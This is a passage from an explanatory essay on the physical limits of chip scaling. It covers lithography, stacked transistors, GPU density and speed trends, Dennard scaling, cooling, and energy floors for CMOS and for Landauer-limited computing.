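so halving both the width and the height quadruples the resistance of a given length. In practice it rises further. Copper wires need a lining to keep the metal from spreading into the insulator, and the lining conducts poorly. With 2 nanometres of lining on each side, a wire 16 nanometres wide has 12 nanometres of copper, but one 8 nanometres wide has only 4. Electrons in such thin copper also keep hitting its surfaces, which raises the resistivity itself. Connections inside a small circuit get shorter as the circuit shrinks, which makes up for part of this. Wires that cross the chip do not.

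Lithography machines print the wires and transistors by projecting a pattern onto the wafer. The most advanced ones use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the diffraction limit applies to them as it does to an optical disc player:

finest pitch = 2k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The factor k cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.3 is already difficult to achieve. At 0.3, a standard EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33 can print lines 25 nanometres apart, and the newer High-NA machines, with an aperture of 0.55, can print them 15 nanometres apart. The aperture of an EUV machine cannot exceed 1, because that would require a liquid between the lens and the wafer, and liquids absorb EUV light.

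A manufacturer can also print finer patterns by exposing and etching the same layer several times. For wires 16 nanometres apart, the extra steps produce broken and wavy lines, according to IBM's *What is a nanostack?* Griselda Bonilla, an IBM researcher quoted there, considers High-NA machines absolutely necessary for making such chips reliably. More Than Moore concludes from its interview with IBM that repeated exposures would also work, but would cost more and produce more faulty chips.

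High-NA machines cost close to $400 million each, about twice as much as standard EUV machines, and each exposure covers half the area. A full-size AI die therefore needs two exposures that join up precisely.

EUV light also causes random printing errors. Each photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon of the deep-ultraviolet light used in older machines, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. At a typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 1,300 photons land on a square 8 nanometres wide. If the light-sensitive coating absorbs a fifth of them, the number absorbed varies at random by about 6 per cent from one square to the next. With hundreds of billions of features on a chip, some receive too little light to print correctly. A higher dose reduces the errors but slows the machine down, which raises manufacturing costs.

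### Better gates, power from the back and new materials

Manufacturers have dealt with leakage by wrapping the gate around more of the channel. In a flat transistor, the gate touches one side of the channel. In the FinFET, which took over in the 2010s, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. The latest design, called gate-all-around, divides the channel into horizontal sheets about 5 nanometres thick, each surrounded by the gate. Samsung introduced it in 2022. Intel's 18A process uses four sheets per transistor, and TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, uses three. Because the gate already covers every side, further improvement has to come from thinner sheets or better materials.

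Delivering power from the back of the chip saves area without shrinking the transistors. The wires that supply power normally share the front of the chip with those that carry signals. Moving them behind the transistors frees space, lets designers use shorter cells, and allows thicker power wires with less resistance. Intel already does this in its 18A process. The gain is available only once, however, because the power wires can't be moved to the back again. It also doesn't guarantee a lead in density, since TSMC's N2 process is considerably denser than 18A with all its wires on the front.

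The next step is to stack the n-type and p-type transistors of each pair instead of placing them side by side. Manufacturers can build both from a single block of silicon layers, or bond a second layer of silicon onto finished transistors and build the upper ones there. Either way, the heat needed to make the upper transistors can damage the lower ones. More Than Moore reports that in IBM's tests of a conventional process, the heat raised the switching voltage from 0.35 to 0.55 volts and increased gate leakage about a hundredfold. Samsung has nevertheless built stacked transistors at a gate pitch of 42 nanometres, according to VLSI Symposium's *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* (2026).

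Two-dimensional materials such as molybdenum disulphide could replace silicon in the channel. They form sheets only a few atoms thick, which a gate controls very well, and their heavier electrons tunnel less. Constantin mentions a transistor from Tsinghua University with a gate 0.34 nanometres long, the thickness of a sheet of graphene. The Belgian research centre imec has come closer to production, making both types of transistor with two-dimensional channels in a factory that handles full-size wafers. But the pitch of these transistors was 50 nanometres, wider than that of silicon transistors already on sale. A 2023 imec roadmap placed two-dimensional materials after several generations of stacked silicon.

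### IBM's nanostack

In June 2026 IBM (2026) announced a stacked design called nanostack that fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail. IBM builds the p-type transistors first, bonds a layer of silicon over them and makes the n-type transistors in that layer. Because the two layers come from different wafers, each can have the crystal orientation in which its type of transistor conducts best. IBM also offsets the upper transistors from the lower ones, like bricks in a wall, so that wires can reach both directly.

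More Than Moore's figures for the prototype and IBM's 2 nm process of 2021 show where the extra density comes from:

| | IBM 2 nm | Nanostack |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nm) | 45–48 | 42–45 |
| Cell height (nm) | 120–140 | 64–72 |
| Density (million per mm²) | 219–273 | 382–548 |

The gate pitch shrinks by only about 6 per cent, while the cell height almost halves. Nearly all of the density gain therefore comes from stacking transistors rather than shrinking them.

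IBM has shown that its NanoStack transistors work, but not that anyone can manufacture chips full of them. Its tests included a working inverter, a circuit of just two transistors, and a bonding layer less than 30 nanometres thick whose thickness varied by no more than 1.5 nanometres across a wafer. The prototype needs only 68 to 70 millivolts for a tenfold change in current, close to the minimum of 60. The gains over IBM's 2 nm process, 50 per cent more speed or 70 per cent less energy use, are projections. *NanoStack Transistor Architecture for CMOS 7A Node and Beyond* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) makes clear that the halving of circuit area is also a projection.

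IBM's transistor count also looks too high. IBM told More Than Moore that its "fingernail" is about 150 square millimetres, so 100 billion transistors on that area would be 667 million per square millimetre, more than the cell dimensions allow. IBM's 2021 announcement overstated density in the same way, and five years later no manufacturer sells a process as dense as the best case for the 2021 design.

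IBM expects production in five years at the earliest. Before then, engineers need to find bonding materials that conduct heat better, ways to inspect buried transistors, and design software that works in three dimensions.

Stacking could in principle continue beyond two layers. IBM argues that its design suits this because every layer has its own power and signal wires. Stacking logic would be less economical than stacking flash memory, where one etching step cuts through hundreds of layers. Each layer of logic needs its own patterning, so adding a second layer roughly doubles the patterning work along with the number of transistors.

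Stacking also makes density claims harder to compare. Huawei bonds finished layers of circuits together and counts the transistors in all of them, which gives 238 million per square millimetre for its 2026 process. More Than Moore objects that anyone could multiply density this way by stacking ordinary chips. It accepts IBM's count because the stacking happens inside each circuit. For buyers of computing power, this distinction matters less than price, and a stack of five chips costs at least as much as five separate chips.

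### How fast density is rising

More Than Moore compares processes by calculating the density of typical logic circuits from their dimensions. The production dates are approximate.

| Process | Start of production | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 14 nm | 2014 | 44 |
| TSMC 10 nm | 2017 | 56 |
| TSMC 7 nm | 2018 | 108 |
| TSMC 5 nm | 2020 | 138 |
| TSMC 3 nm (N3P) | 2024 | 224 |
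| Samsung 2 nm | 2025 | 206 |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | 184 |
| TSMC 2 nm (N2) | 2025 | 236 |

Moore's law would require transistor density to grow by 41 per cent a year. Intel's grew by 14 per cent a year from 2014 to 2025. TSMC's grew by about 18 per cent a year counting from 2017, but by 11 per cent counting from 2018, because its 7 nm process was almost twice as dense as the one it had introduced a year earlier. The table shows a gain of only 5 per cent for the last step, but that figure compares different families of circuit designs. TSMC claims a gain of about 15 per cent for whole chips.

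TSMC's next full generation, A14, will raise chip density by about 20 per cent over N2, according to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026). Mass production is planned for 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026). A gain of 20 per cent in two and a half to three years is 6 to 8 per cent a year, a rate at which density doubles in about a decade. A14 is also expected to have smaller SRAM cells, at under 0.017 square micrometres. That would be a fifth smaller than the 0.021 TSMC published for N2, but only slightly smaller than the 0.0175 in More Than Moore's list.

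A14 is on schedule, and *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reports that it is progressing faster than N2 did at the same stage. Anything much denser is unlikely to reach volume production before the early 2030s. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, says it takes five to seven years to develop a new generation, build the factories and reach high volume, according to *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (TechNews, 2026). The processes TSMC plans to introduce by 2029 are therefore already in development, and A13 and A12 follow A14 by only a year.

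Higher density used to matter partly because it made each transistor cheaper. Constantin cites estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. If so, buyers of newer chips have been paying for speed and energy efficiency, and the falling price of AI computation has come from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor.

### What the processor records show

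The public MIT Processor Database, released on 17 November 2026, covers central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. It began about five years earlier as a collection of CPU data (Koomey 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, and Zachary Schmidt later combined their work with that of Neil Thompson's group at MIT.

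*What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) charts the average number of transistors on a CPU each year from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years. Koomey concludes that Moore's law "is definitely slowing". The chart supports the slowdown visible in the density figures, but it doesn't measure density, because the number of transistors per chip also depends on how large manufacturers make their chips.

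Growth in GPU speed has not slowed in the same way. Del Sozzo, Thompson and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted an exponential curve, Y = αe^(βt), to each quantity by taking logarithms and fitting a straight line, which gives a doubling time of ln 2/β. They then repeated the analysis using only the fastest GPU of each year.

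| Quantity | Doubling time, all GPUs (years) | Doubling time, fastest each year (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit numbers | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Memory size | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Launch price | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Power | 15 | 8.5 |

The speeds are peak figures from data sheets. The price trend is based on 68 GPUs, because Nvidia seldom publishes prices. The power trend for all GPUs is weak, since 60 of the 102 draw between 200 and 300 watts whatever their age. The fastest chips better reflect what AI companies buy, and their power draw rose from 171 to 1,100 watts.

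The speed trend also depends on what counts as the same kind of chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat the tensor cores that Nvidia introduced in 2017, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, as a continuation of the ordinary arithmetic units before them. Epoch AI analysed the two separately, included many other devices, and found that 16-bit speed grew 36 per cent a year, compared with 62 per cent in Del Sozzo and colleagues' analysis. The higher figure describes the gains buyers got, but part of it comes from the switch to specialised units, which Nvidia cannot repeat.

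### How much of the speed came from density

Del Sozzo and colleagues do not calculate how much density contributed, but Nvidia's specifications for the P100 of 2016 and the B200 of 2024, both near the top of their range, allow a rough estimate. This estimate assumes that each of the B200's two dies measures 800 square millimetres.

| Source of the gain | P100 | B200 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 25 million | 130 million | 5.2 |
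| Silicon area | 610 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 2.6 |
| Clock speed | 1.48 GHz | about 1.86 GHz | 1.25 |
| 16-bit operations per transistor per tick | – | – | 6.2 |
| Total 16-bit speed | 21 trillion per second | 2,250 trillion per second | 106 |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, density accounts for about 35 per cent of the gain. The B200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers four times as fast as with 16-bit ones. Including this speedup raises the total gain to more than 400-fold and lowers density's share to 27 per cent. Nvidia gave manufacturing a smaller role in its breakdown because it attributed the full benefit of new arithmetic units to the units themselves.

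The 6.2-fold gain in operations per transistor will be hard to repeat. Most of it came from tensor cores, and some came from removing circuits that AI does not need. For example, the speed of Nvidia's chips on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often use, peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen as the company gave the space to shorter formats. Designers can remove such circuits only once. Shortening numbers from 4 bits to 1 would increase operations per transistor only about fourfold, if models could work at that precision at all.

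Manufacturers can keep adding dies to a package, which makes a single chip faster but does not make computation much cheaper. Density is the factor in the table that they can most clearly raise again, but it is rising slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt for similar reasons that GPU speed will keep growing at its past rate. They describe lower precision and multi-die chips as short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns.

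### Whether density will stop rising around 2030

Constantin argues in a 2023 essay in *Asterisk* magazine that transistors can keep shrinking for less than a decade, for two independent reasons. Gates would reach the 4-to-5-nanometre limit by about 2030. Lithography would reach its own limit around 2029, according to Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's main technology roadmap.

The "cliff" in the essay's title refers to transistor size, and Constantin does not expect density to stop increasing at that point. She estimates that stacking and advanced packaging could raise density at least tenfold by 2030, and perhaps tenfold again in the following decade.

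Veedrac, a pseudonymous blogger, was more optimistic about physical limits in 2021. AI chips then had about 50 million transistors per square millimetre, and the roadmap implied about a billion by 2028, a twentyfold gain. Veedrac calculated that even a block of 100 stacked layers of such transistors would contain about 2 billion atoms per transistor. A transistor as tall as it is wide, with ten times its volume set aside for wiring, would need only 20 million. The physical limits therefore seemed to allow another hundredfold gain in density, but Veedrac did not name a technology that could achieve it or predict when one would arrive.

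Veedrac's own review, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, finds a "stark lack of progress" in density, with the densest chips improving by only about 35 per cent. Veedrac had underestimated how much SRAM would limit the density of whole chips, and had hoped for too much from new memory technologies, most of which have since produced little news. The roadmap has meanwhile delayed 8-nanometre lines and gaps from 2028 to 2033. It attributes part of the delay to better circuit layouts and packaging, which made finer lines less urgent. Veedrac leaves open whether the delay means scaling has plateaued or engineers keep finding easier gains, but says the evidence favours Moore's law running into trouble.

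Both forecasts for this decade were too high. Veedrac took a figure of 1 billion transistors per square millimetre from the roadmap, but TSMC's A14 should have roughly 280 million in 2028. Constantin's tenfold gain by 2030 would require about 2 billion, unless Constantin was counting separate chips stacked in one package.

Constantin's case against further shrinking has held up better, although its argument about gate length is weaker than its argument about lithography. Gates have stayed well above the tunnelling limit, and shortening them to that limit would add little density. In lithography, the finest lines the roadmap now projects are 7 nanometres wide, about half the wavelength of EUV light, and it expects them in 2034. Today's finest lines are 10 to 12 nanometres wide, so shrinking them to 7 would raise density by a factor of two or three if everything else shrank in proportion.

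Stacking could add to that, and IBM's prototype makes it more credible than it was when either author wrote. If nanostack reaches production between 2031 and 2033 at a density within its calculated range, the density of leading chips will have grown by 7 to 17 per cent a year since 2025. At those rates, they would reach a billion transistors per square millimetre between about 2035 and 2047.

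## Clock speed, energy and heat

Transistors on leading chips are still slowly getting denser, but clock speed has almost stopped rising. Between 1990 and 2004, the clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors rose from 33 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz (GHz, or billion steps per second), an increase of about 40 per cent a year. Over the next twenty years it rose by only about 2.5 per cent a year, to 6.2 GHz, and the processors could reach that speed only in short bursts. Engineers could build transistors that switched faster, but a chip full of them would have overheated.

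### Dennard scaling

Each time a circuit switches, it charges or discharges the small capacitance of its gates and wires. The power this takes is

power = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance that switches, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every length in a transistor by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor. The gate's area falls by k² but its insulator also gets thinner by k, so the capacitance falls by k. The shorter transistor switches k times as fast. The table compares this rule, now called Dennard scaling, with what happens if the voltage stays the same.

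| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage squared | 1/k² | 1 |
| Clock speed | k | k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | k² |

As long as the voltage fell, each generation of chips had more transistors and a faster clock but produced the same heat per square millimetre. A typical generation shrank the transistors' dimensions by a factor k of about 1.4, which doubled the number that fit in a given area. If the voltage stays fixed while the clock speed rises by the same factor, the heat from that area doubles too. Even at a constant clock speed, it rises by a factor of 1.4.

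### Why the voltage stopped falling

Intel's desktop processors ran at 5 volts in 1990 and about 1.3 volts in 2004. Leading chips today use about 0.7 volts. Voltage has fallen more slowly since 2004 because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off. Cutting a transistor's current tenfold takes a change of at least 60 millivolts in gate voltage, however small the transistor is. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, designers also have to lower the voltage at which the transistor switches on, and each 100-millivolt reduction in that voltage multiplies the leakage by at least ten.

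Leakage was negligible in early chips. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage used about 0.01 per cent as much power as switching when transistors had features of 1 micrometre, and roughly 10 per cent as much at 100 nanometres, which manufacturers reached in the early 2000s. Lowering the threshold voltage by another 100 millivolts at that point would have made leakage use as much power as switching.

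The FinFET's better gate later solved much of the leakage problem. By Ho and colleagues' figures, an idle chip with 80 billion older transistors would leak about 520 watts, and one with 80 billion FinFETs would leak about 0.01 watts. But better gates allowed only a modest cut in voltage. The paper cites an argument that a practical transistor needs at least around 0.5 volts, with about 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and another 0.3 to drive enough current.

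### The 10 GHz chip and the move to parallel processors

Intel expected the design of its Pentium 4 to reach 10 GHz. The fastest version, sold from 2004, ran at 3.8 GHz and produced 115 watts of heat from a die of about 1.1 square centimetres. At 10 GHz and the same voltage, the same die would have produced about 300 watts. In practice it would have produced more, because circuits usually need a higher voltage to run faster. Intel cancelled a 4 GHz version that year and switched to chips with several processors, or cores, on one die.

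Several slow cores do more work per watt than one fast core. The highest speed a circuit can reach rises roughly in proportion to its voltage, so its power rises roughly as the cube of its speed. A core slowed to 80 per cent of full speed uses about 51 per cent of the power. Two such cores therefore use about as much power as one at full speed and do 60 per cent more work.

The extra cores help only if the work can be divided among them. If a fraction s of a program has to run one step after another, n cores speed it up by

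speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) reports that clock speeds have been stuck at 3 to 4 GHz for nearly two decades, while the number of cores on a processor went from one to 16, 32 or more. Most existing software was poorly suited to running on many cores, and programmers had to rewrite it to gain anything from new chips. If 5 per cent of a program's work must run in sequence, 256 cores make it less than 19 times as fast as one core would, and no number of cores can make it more than 20 times as fast.

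Neural networks suit parallel hardware unusually well because they consist mostly of large matrix multiplications whose parts can be computed independently. The end of clock-speed growth therefore held back AI less than most other software. AI chips give up much more clock speed for parallelism than desktop processors do. The MI455X, which AMD launched in July 2026, has 256 processing blocks and a peak clock speed of 2.4 GHz, well below that of the 2004 Pentium 4.

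### Moving a number costs more than using it

Ho and colleagues collected typical energy costs for current chips. A femtojoule (fJ) is 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

| Operation | Energy (fJ) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | about 5,000 |

Sending a 16-bit number across the chip takes sixteen one-bit transfers and uses as much energy as 64 arithmetic operations. Reading it from DRAM uses as much as about 530. Moving data takes this much energy because of the capacitance of the wires, which has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. Smaller transistors reduce the energy of arithmetic, but they don't shorten a wire that runs from one side of the chip to the other.

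The effect is largest when a model generates text for one user, because the chip then uses each weight only once per token. Reading 70 billion one-byte weights takes about 2.8 joules at 5,000 fJ per bit. The 140 billion operations that use them take about 0.02 joules, even assuming each needs as much energy as a 16-bit operation. Fetching the weights therefore uses more than 99 per cent of the energy. Serving many users together shares that energy among them, along with the waiting time.

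### Heat and cooling in 2026

AI chips now use far more power than the Pentium 4 did, mainly because they are far larger.

| Chip | Year | Power (W) | Processor area (cm²) | Watts per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4, 3.8 GHz | 2004 | 115 | 1.1 | about 100 |
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 300 | 6.1 | 49 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 700 | 8.1 | 86 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 1,800–2,300 | about 16 | 110–140 |

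The figures for Nvidia's chips are a little too high, because their power ratings include the memory beside the processor. Heat per square centimetre has risen by at most 40 per cent since 2004. Rubin's exact power is uncertain. Nvidia originally announced 1,800 watts, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives 2,300 watts from an unofficial source. AMD has not published a figure for the MI455X, but ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts it above 2,000 watts, up from 1,400 for the previous model.

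Air is no longer a convenient way to remove this much heat. A litre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature. Removing 2,300 watts with a rise of 10°C takes a little over 3 litres of water a minute, compared with about 11,400 litres of air. Rubin systems have no fans, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog. Liquid cools every component and can enter at up to 45°C.

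Warm coolant saves energy because outside air can cool a 45°C liquid in most climates, so a data centre often doesn't need a chiller, as ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains. The disadvantage is a smaller temperature difference between the chip and the coolant, only 40 degrees if the silicon has to stay below 85°C. Some spots on a chip also get much hotter than the average. Tom's Hardware's *Diamond-infused watercooling coldplates for 2,300W Nvidia Rubin drop temps* reports hotspots of 770 watts per square centimetre on Rubin, and a manufacturer's claim that its diamond-lined cold plates lower temperatures by up to 22°C. For the next chip, Rubin Ultra, *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra cooling* (Lee, 2026) compares coolant channels 0.1 millimetres wide with vapour chambers, which carry heat by evaporating and condensing a fluid.

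Laboratory cooling can remove far more heat than these chips produce. 鲍 reports that a team at KAIST, a South Korean university, cut channels into the silicon itself and kept a chip below 100°C at 2,000 watts per square centimetre using room-temperature water. That is about as much heat as fourteen layers of transistors would produce if each matched Rubin's, though heat from the middle of a real stack would also have to pass through the other layers. Pumping the water used about 1 watt for every 106,000 watts of heat removed. The team made the channels at temperatures below 350°C, which existing chip factories can accommodate.

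Cooling can therefore handle hotter chips, but it doesn't reduce the electricity they use. With a fixed power supply, computing can grow only by using less energy per operation.

### A floor for the energy of an operation

Ho and colleagues, all then at Epoch AI, estimated how far that energy can fall in CMOS chips that work broadly like today's. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

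E = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Q is the energy to switch one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation. The model pairs each switching transistor with one wire, so N is also the number of wires. The wires have average length L and capacitance c per metre, and V is the supply voltage. The estimate is for operations on 4-bit numbers, the shortest in common use.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Geometric midpoint |
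|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q (J) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Switches (and wires), N | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance, c (F/m) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Wire length, L (nm) | 12.5 | 190 | 49 |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

At the midpoints, the two parts are almost equal:

- Transistors: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules
- Wires: 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 49 × 10⁻⁹ × 300 × 0.06 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

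The total is about 0.1 fJ, or 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

The ranges are wide, so the researchers drew many random combinations of values instead of relying on the midpoints. They treated each factor of ten within a range as equally likely and allowed for correlations between the quantities. The results centre on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about half the figure the midpoints give. The centre is lower because the two energies are added, so a high value for either one makes the total large even when the other is low. About two-thirds of the outcomes fall within a factor of five of the centre.

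A multiplier for 16-bit numbers needs about 16 times as many parts as one for 4-bit numbers. Dividing the 4-bit limit by 16 gives a 16-bit limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, so the central estimate allows about a 200-fold improvement, with a likely range of 50 to 1,000.

### Headroom from the chips of 2026

Three years of new chips have used up part of that factor. The next table gives the ratio of the model's central limit to each chip's peak speed per watt, based on the peak speeds that NVIDIA and AMD publish. The ratio for the MI455X is based on an assumed power of 2,000 watts.

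| Chip | 16-bit operations per joule | Headroom at 16 bits | 4-bit operations per joule | Headroom at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 trillion | 210 | – | – |
| Rubin at 1,800 W | 2.2 trillion | 130 | 19 trillion | 240 |
| Rubin at 2,300 W | 1.7 trillion | 170 | 15 trillion | 310 |
| MI455X | 2.5 trillion | 120 | 20 trillion | 230 |

Headroom is larger at 4 bits because 4-bit operations on these chips take about an eighth or a ninth of the energy of 16-bit ones, while under the model they would take a sixteenth. Real workloads fall short of these peaks, as AMD admitted about the MI455X, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*.

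The table also shows that recent gains came mostly from shorter number formats. At 16 bits, Rubin is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, a gain of 5 to 12 per cent a year. With each chip at its shortest floating-point format, 8 bits for the H100 and 4 for Rubin, Rubin is five to seven times as efficient, a gain of 50 to 60 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) already recorded 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule for Meta's MTIA chip, about as many as Rubin performs.

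Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still puts the improvement in AI hardware's energy efficiency at roughly 40 per cent a year. At that rate, chips would use up the 4-bit headroom in about sixteen years, in the early 2040s. But number formats can't get much shorter, so efficiency gains may slow long before chips get near the floor. If efficiency improved by only 12 per cent a year, the 16-bit headroom would last for more than forty years.

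### How firm the floor is

Ho and colleagues' wire length is hard to reconcile with the size of transistors. They take the average wire to be about five times as long as the distance from one gate to the next, so their midpoint of 49 nanometres would put the gates about 10 nanometres apart, which is less than the length of a single gate today. Stacking transistors could replace some long wires with short vertical ones, but probably not enough to shorten the average wire fivefold.

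The figure for energy per switch is also optimistic. At 0.24 volts, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules is the energy stored by about nine electrons. A transistor that worked with so few electrons would be very sensitive to the random differences between transistors, which are already a problem for designers.

The industry's 2022 roadmap gives more cautious values for the wires in 2037: gates 38 nanometres apart, a supply of 0.6 volts and no change in wire capacitance. With those figures and every other input at its midpoint, the model gives 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule, only 12 to 16 times better than Rubin. Later chips could do better, since the roadmap covers only what manufacturers expect to build in the next decade or so, but most of the 200-fold headroom depends on improvements that nobody has scheduled.

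The model's largest omission is the energy used to fetch data from memory, since it counts the short wires inside an arithmetic unit but not the trip to DRAM. Reading one 4-bit number from DRAM takes about 20,000 fJ, while the model's central estimate of the floor for an operation is 0.2 fJ. A chip would have to use each number about 100,000 times before the fetch took no more energy than the arithmetic. Given its ratio of speed to memory bandwidth, Rubin needs to use each number only about 900 times to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. At that rate, fetching would add 22 fJ to every operation, which is about 100 times the floor and more than a third of the total energy per operation on Rubin.

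A chip can reuse each number it fetches more often if it has more on-chip memory. To multiply two blocks of b × b numbers, it stores about b² numbers and uses each one b times, so reuse grows only as the square root of memory. Increasing reuse 100 times takes 10,000 times the memory, and SRAM has nearly stopped getting denser. Moving DRAM closer to the processor would instead reduce the energy each fetch uses.

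Some other estimates are too pessimistic. Katti and colleagues, who cite Ho and colleagues among their sources, put the minimum energy of a CMOS operation at about 100 fJ, but Rubin's 4-bit operations already take 51 to 66 fJ. The 100 fJ figure is closer to the energy 16-bit arithmetic uses today than to any limit in the model.

The floor also applies only to conventional CMOS chips, not to chips that compute inside the memory, use light or handle continuous signals instead of 0s and 1s. These alternatives have been expected to save large amounts of energy for years, but they have not overtaken ordinary chips. Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell (2021), in *Bridging the Band Gap*, surveyed AI hardware built from new materials and devices, and found that it generally performed worse than digital CMOS and showed no trend of improvement. Intel's brain-inspired Loihi 2, a digital chip, performs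 15 trillion operations per joule in Katti and colleagues' comparison, nearly three times the H100's figure. Rubin now performs about as many per joule at 4 bits, though the operations are not equivalent.

Energy efficiency will matter more to the price of computing as chips get cheaper. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the chips had been free, computing would still have cost one-eleventh as much. Any further fall in price would require cheaper electricity or less energy per operation. The world's energy supply would still allow training runs far larger than GPT-4's. With all the primary energy the world used in 2021, chips at the 16-bit limit could perform about 10³⁵ operations in a year, which Ho and colleagues put at roughly 10 billion times GPT-4's training compute.

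### The Landauer limit

The CMOS floor depends on how engineers build transistors. In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer described a much lower limit that applies to any device that erases information.

Suppose a box contains a single gas molecule, and the molecule's position stores a bit: left for 0 and right for 1. To erase the bit, a machine has to put the molecule on the left whichever side it started on. It can do this by removing the partition in the middle and pushing a piston in from the right until the volume has halved. A single molecule at temperature T exerts a pressure of kT divided by the volume, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the work is

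W = ∫ (kT / volume) d(volume), from half the box to the whole box = kT ln 2

The molecule ends with the same energy as before, so all the work leaves the box as heat. Pushing faster takes more work, and no method can take less than kT ln 2, which is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, about room temperature. Experimenters confirmed the limit in 2012 with a microscopic bead that laser light held in one of two positions.

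Converting this into operations per joule requires assuming how many bits each operation erases. According to Tye and colleagues, multiplying two 32-bit numbers and adding the result to a total takes about 1,000 logic gates. This counts as two FLOP, so if each gate erases one bit, each FLOP erases about 500 bits.

| Assumption | Bits erased per FLOP | Limit (FLOP per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, one erasure per gate | 500 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
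| 4-bit, one erasure per switch in the CMOS model | 300 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 4-bit, erasing only the information that the result loses | 4 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row is for a circuit that replaces two 4-bit numbers with one and keeps all its intermediate results until it can clear them without erasing anything. The middle row is the closest to real chips. Its value is 60,000 to 80,000 times what Rubin achieves and about 250 times the value at the central CMOS floor, so ordinary chips will reach the CMOS floor first.

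Part of that gap exists because devices must switch reliably. Heat carries a device over an energy barrier with a probability of about exp(−barrier/kT), the same relation that governs grains on a hard disk. With a barrier of only kT ln 2, the probability is one half, so the device couldn't hold a bit. The CMOS model's midpoint is about 42 kT. A chip with 100 billion transistors and a 2 GHz clock has 2 × 10²⁰ opportunities for such an error each second. It would make about 140 errors a second at 42 kT and one a week at 60 kT. Reliable switching therefore uses at least several dozen times the Landauer limit, unless the chip recovers the energy afterwards.

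### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy. An ordinary AND gate discards information, because an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. One such gate takes two bits, a and b, and returns a and a second bit that shows whether a and b differ.

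Such a computer would fill up with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to clear them without erasing anything. The computer runs the program, copies the answer, then runs the program backwards until the memory is in its original state. This takes about twice as many steps and enough memory to hold all the intermediate results.

The hardware also has to recover the energy of each switch. An ordinary chip connects a capacitor directly to the supply and loses ½CV² as heat. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the loss is about

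energy lost = CV² × (RC / t)

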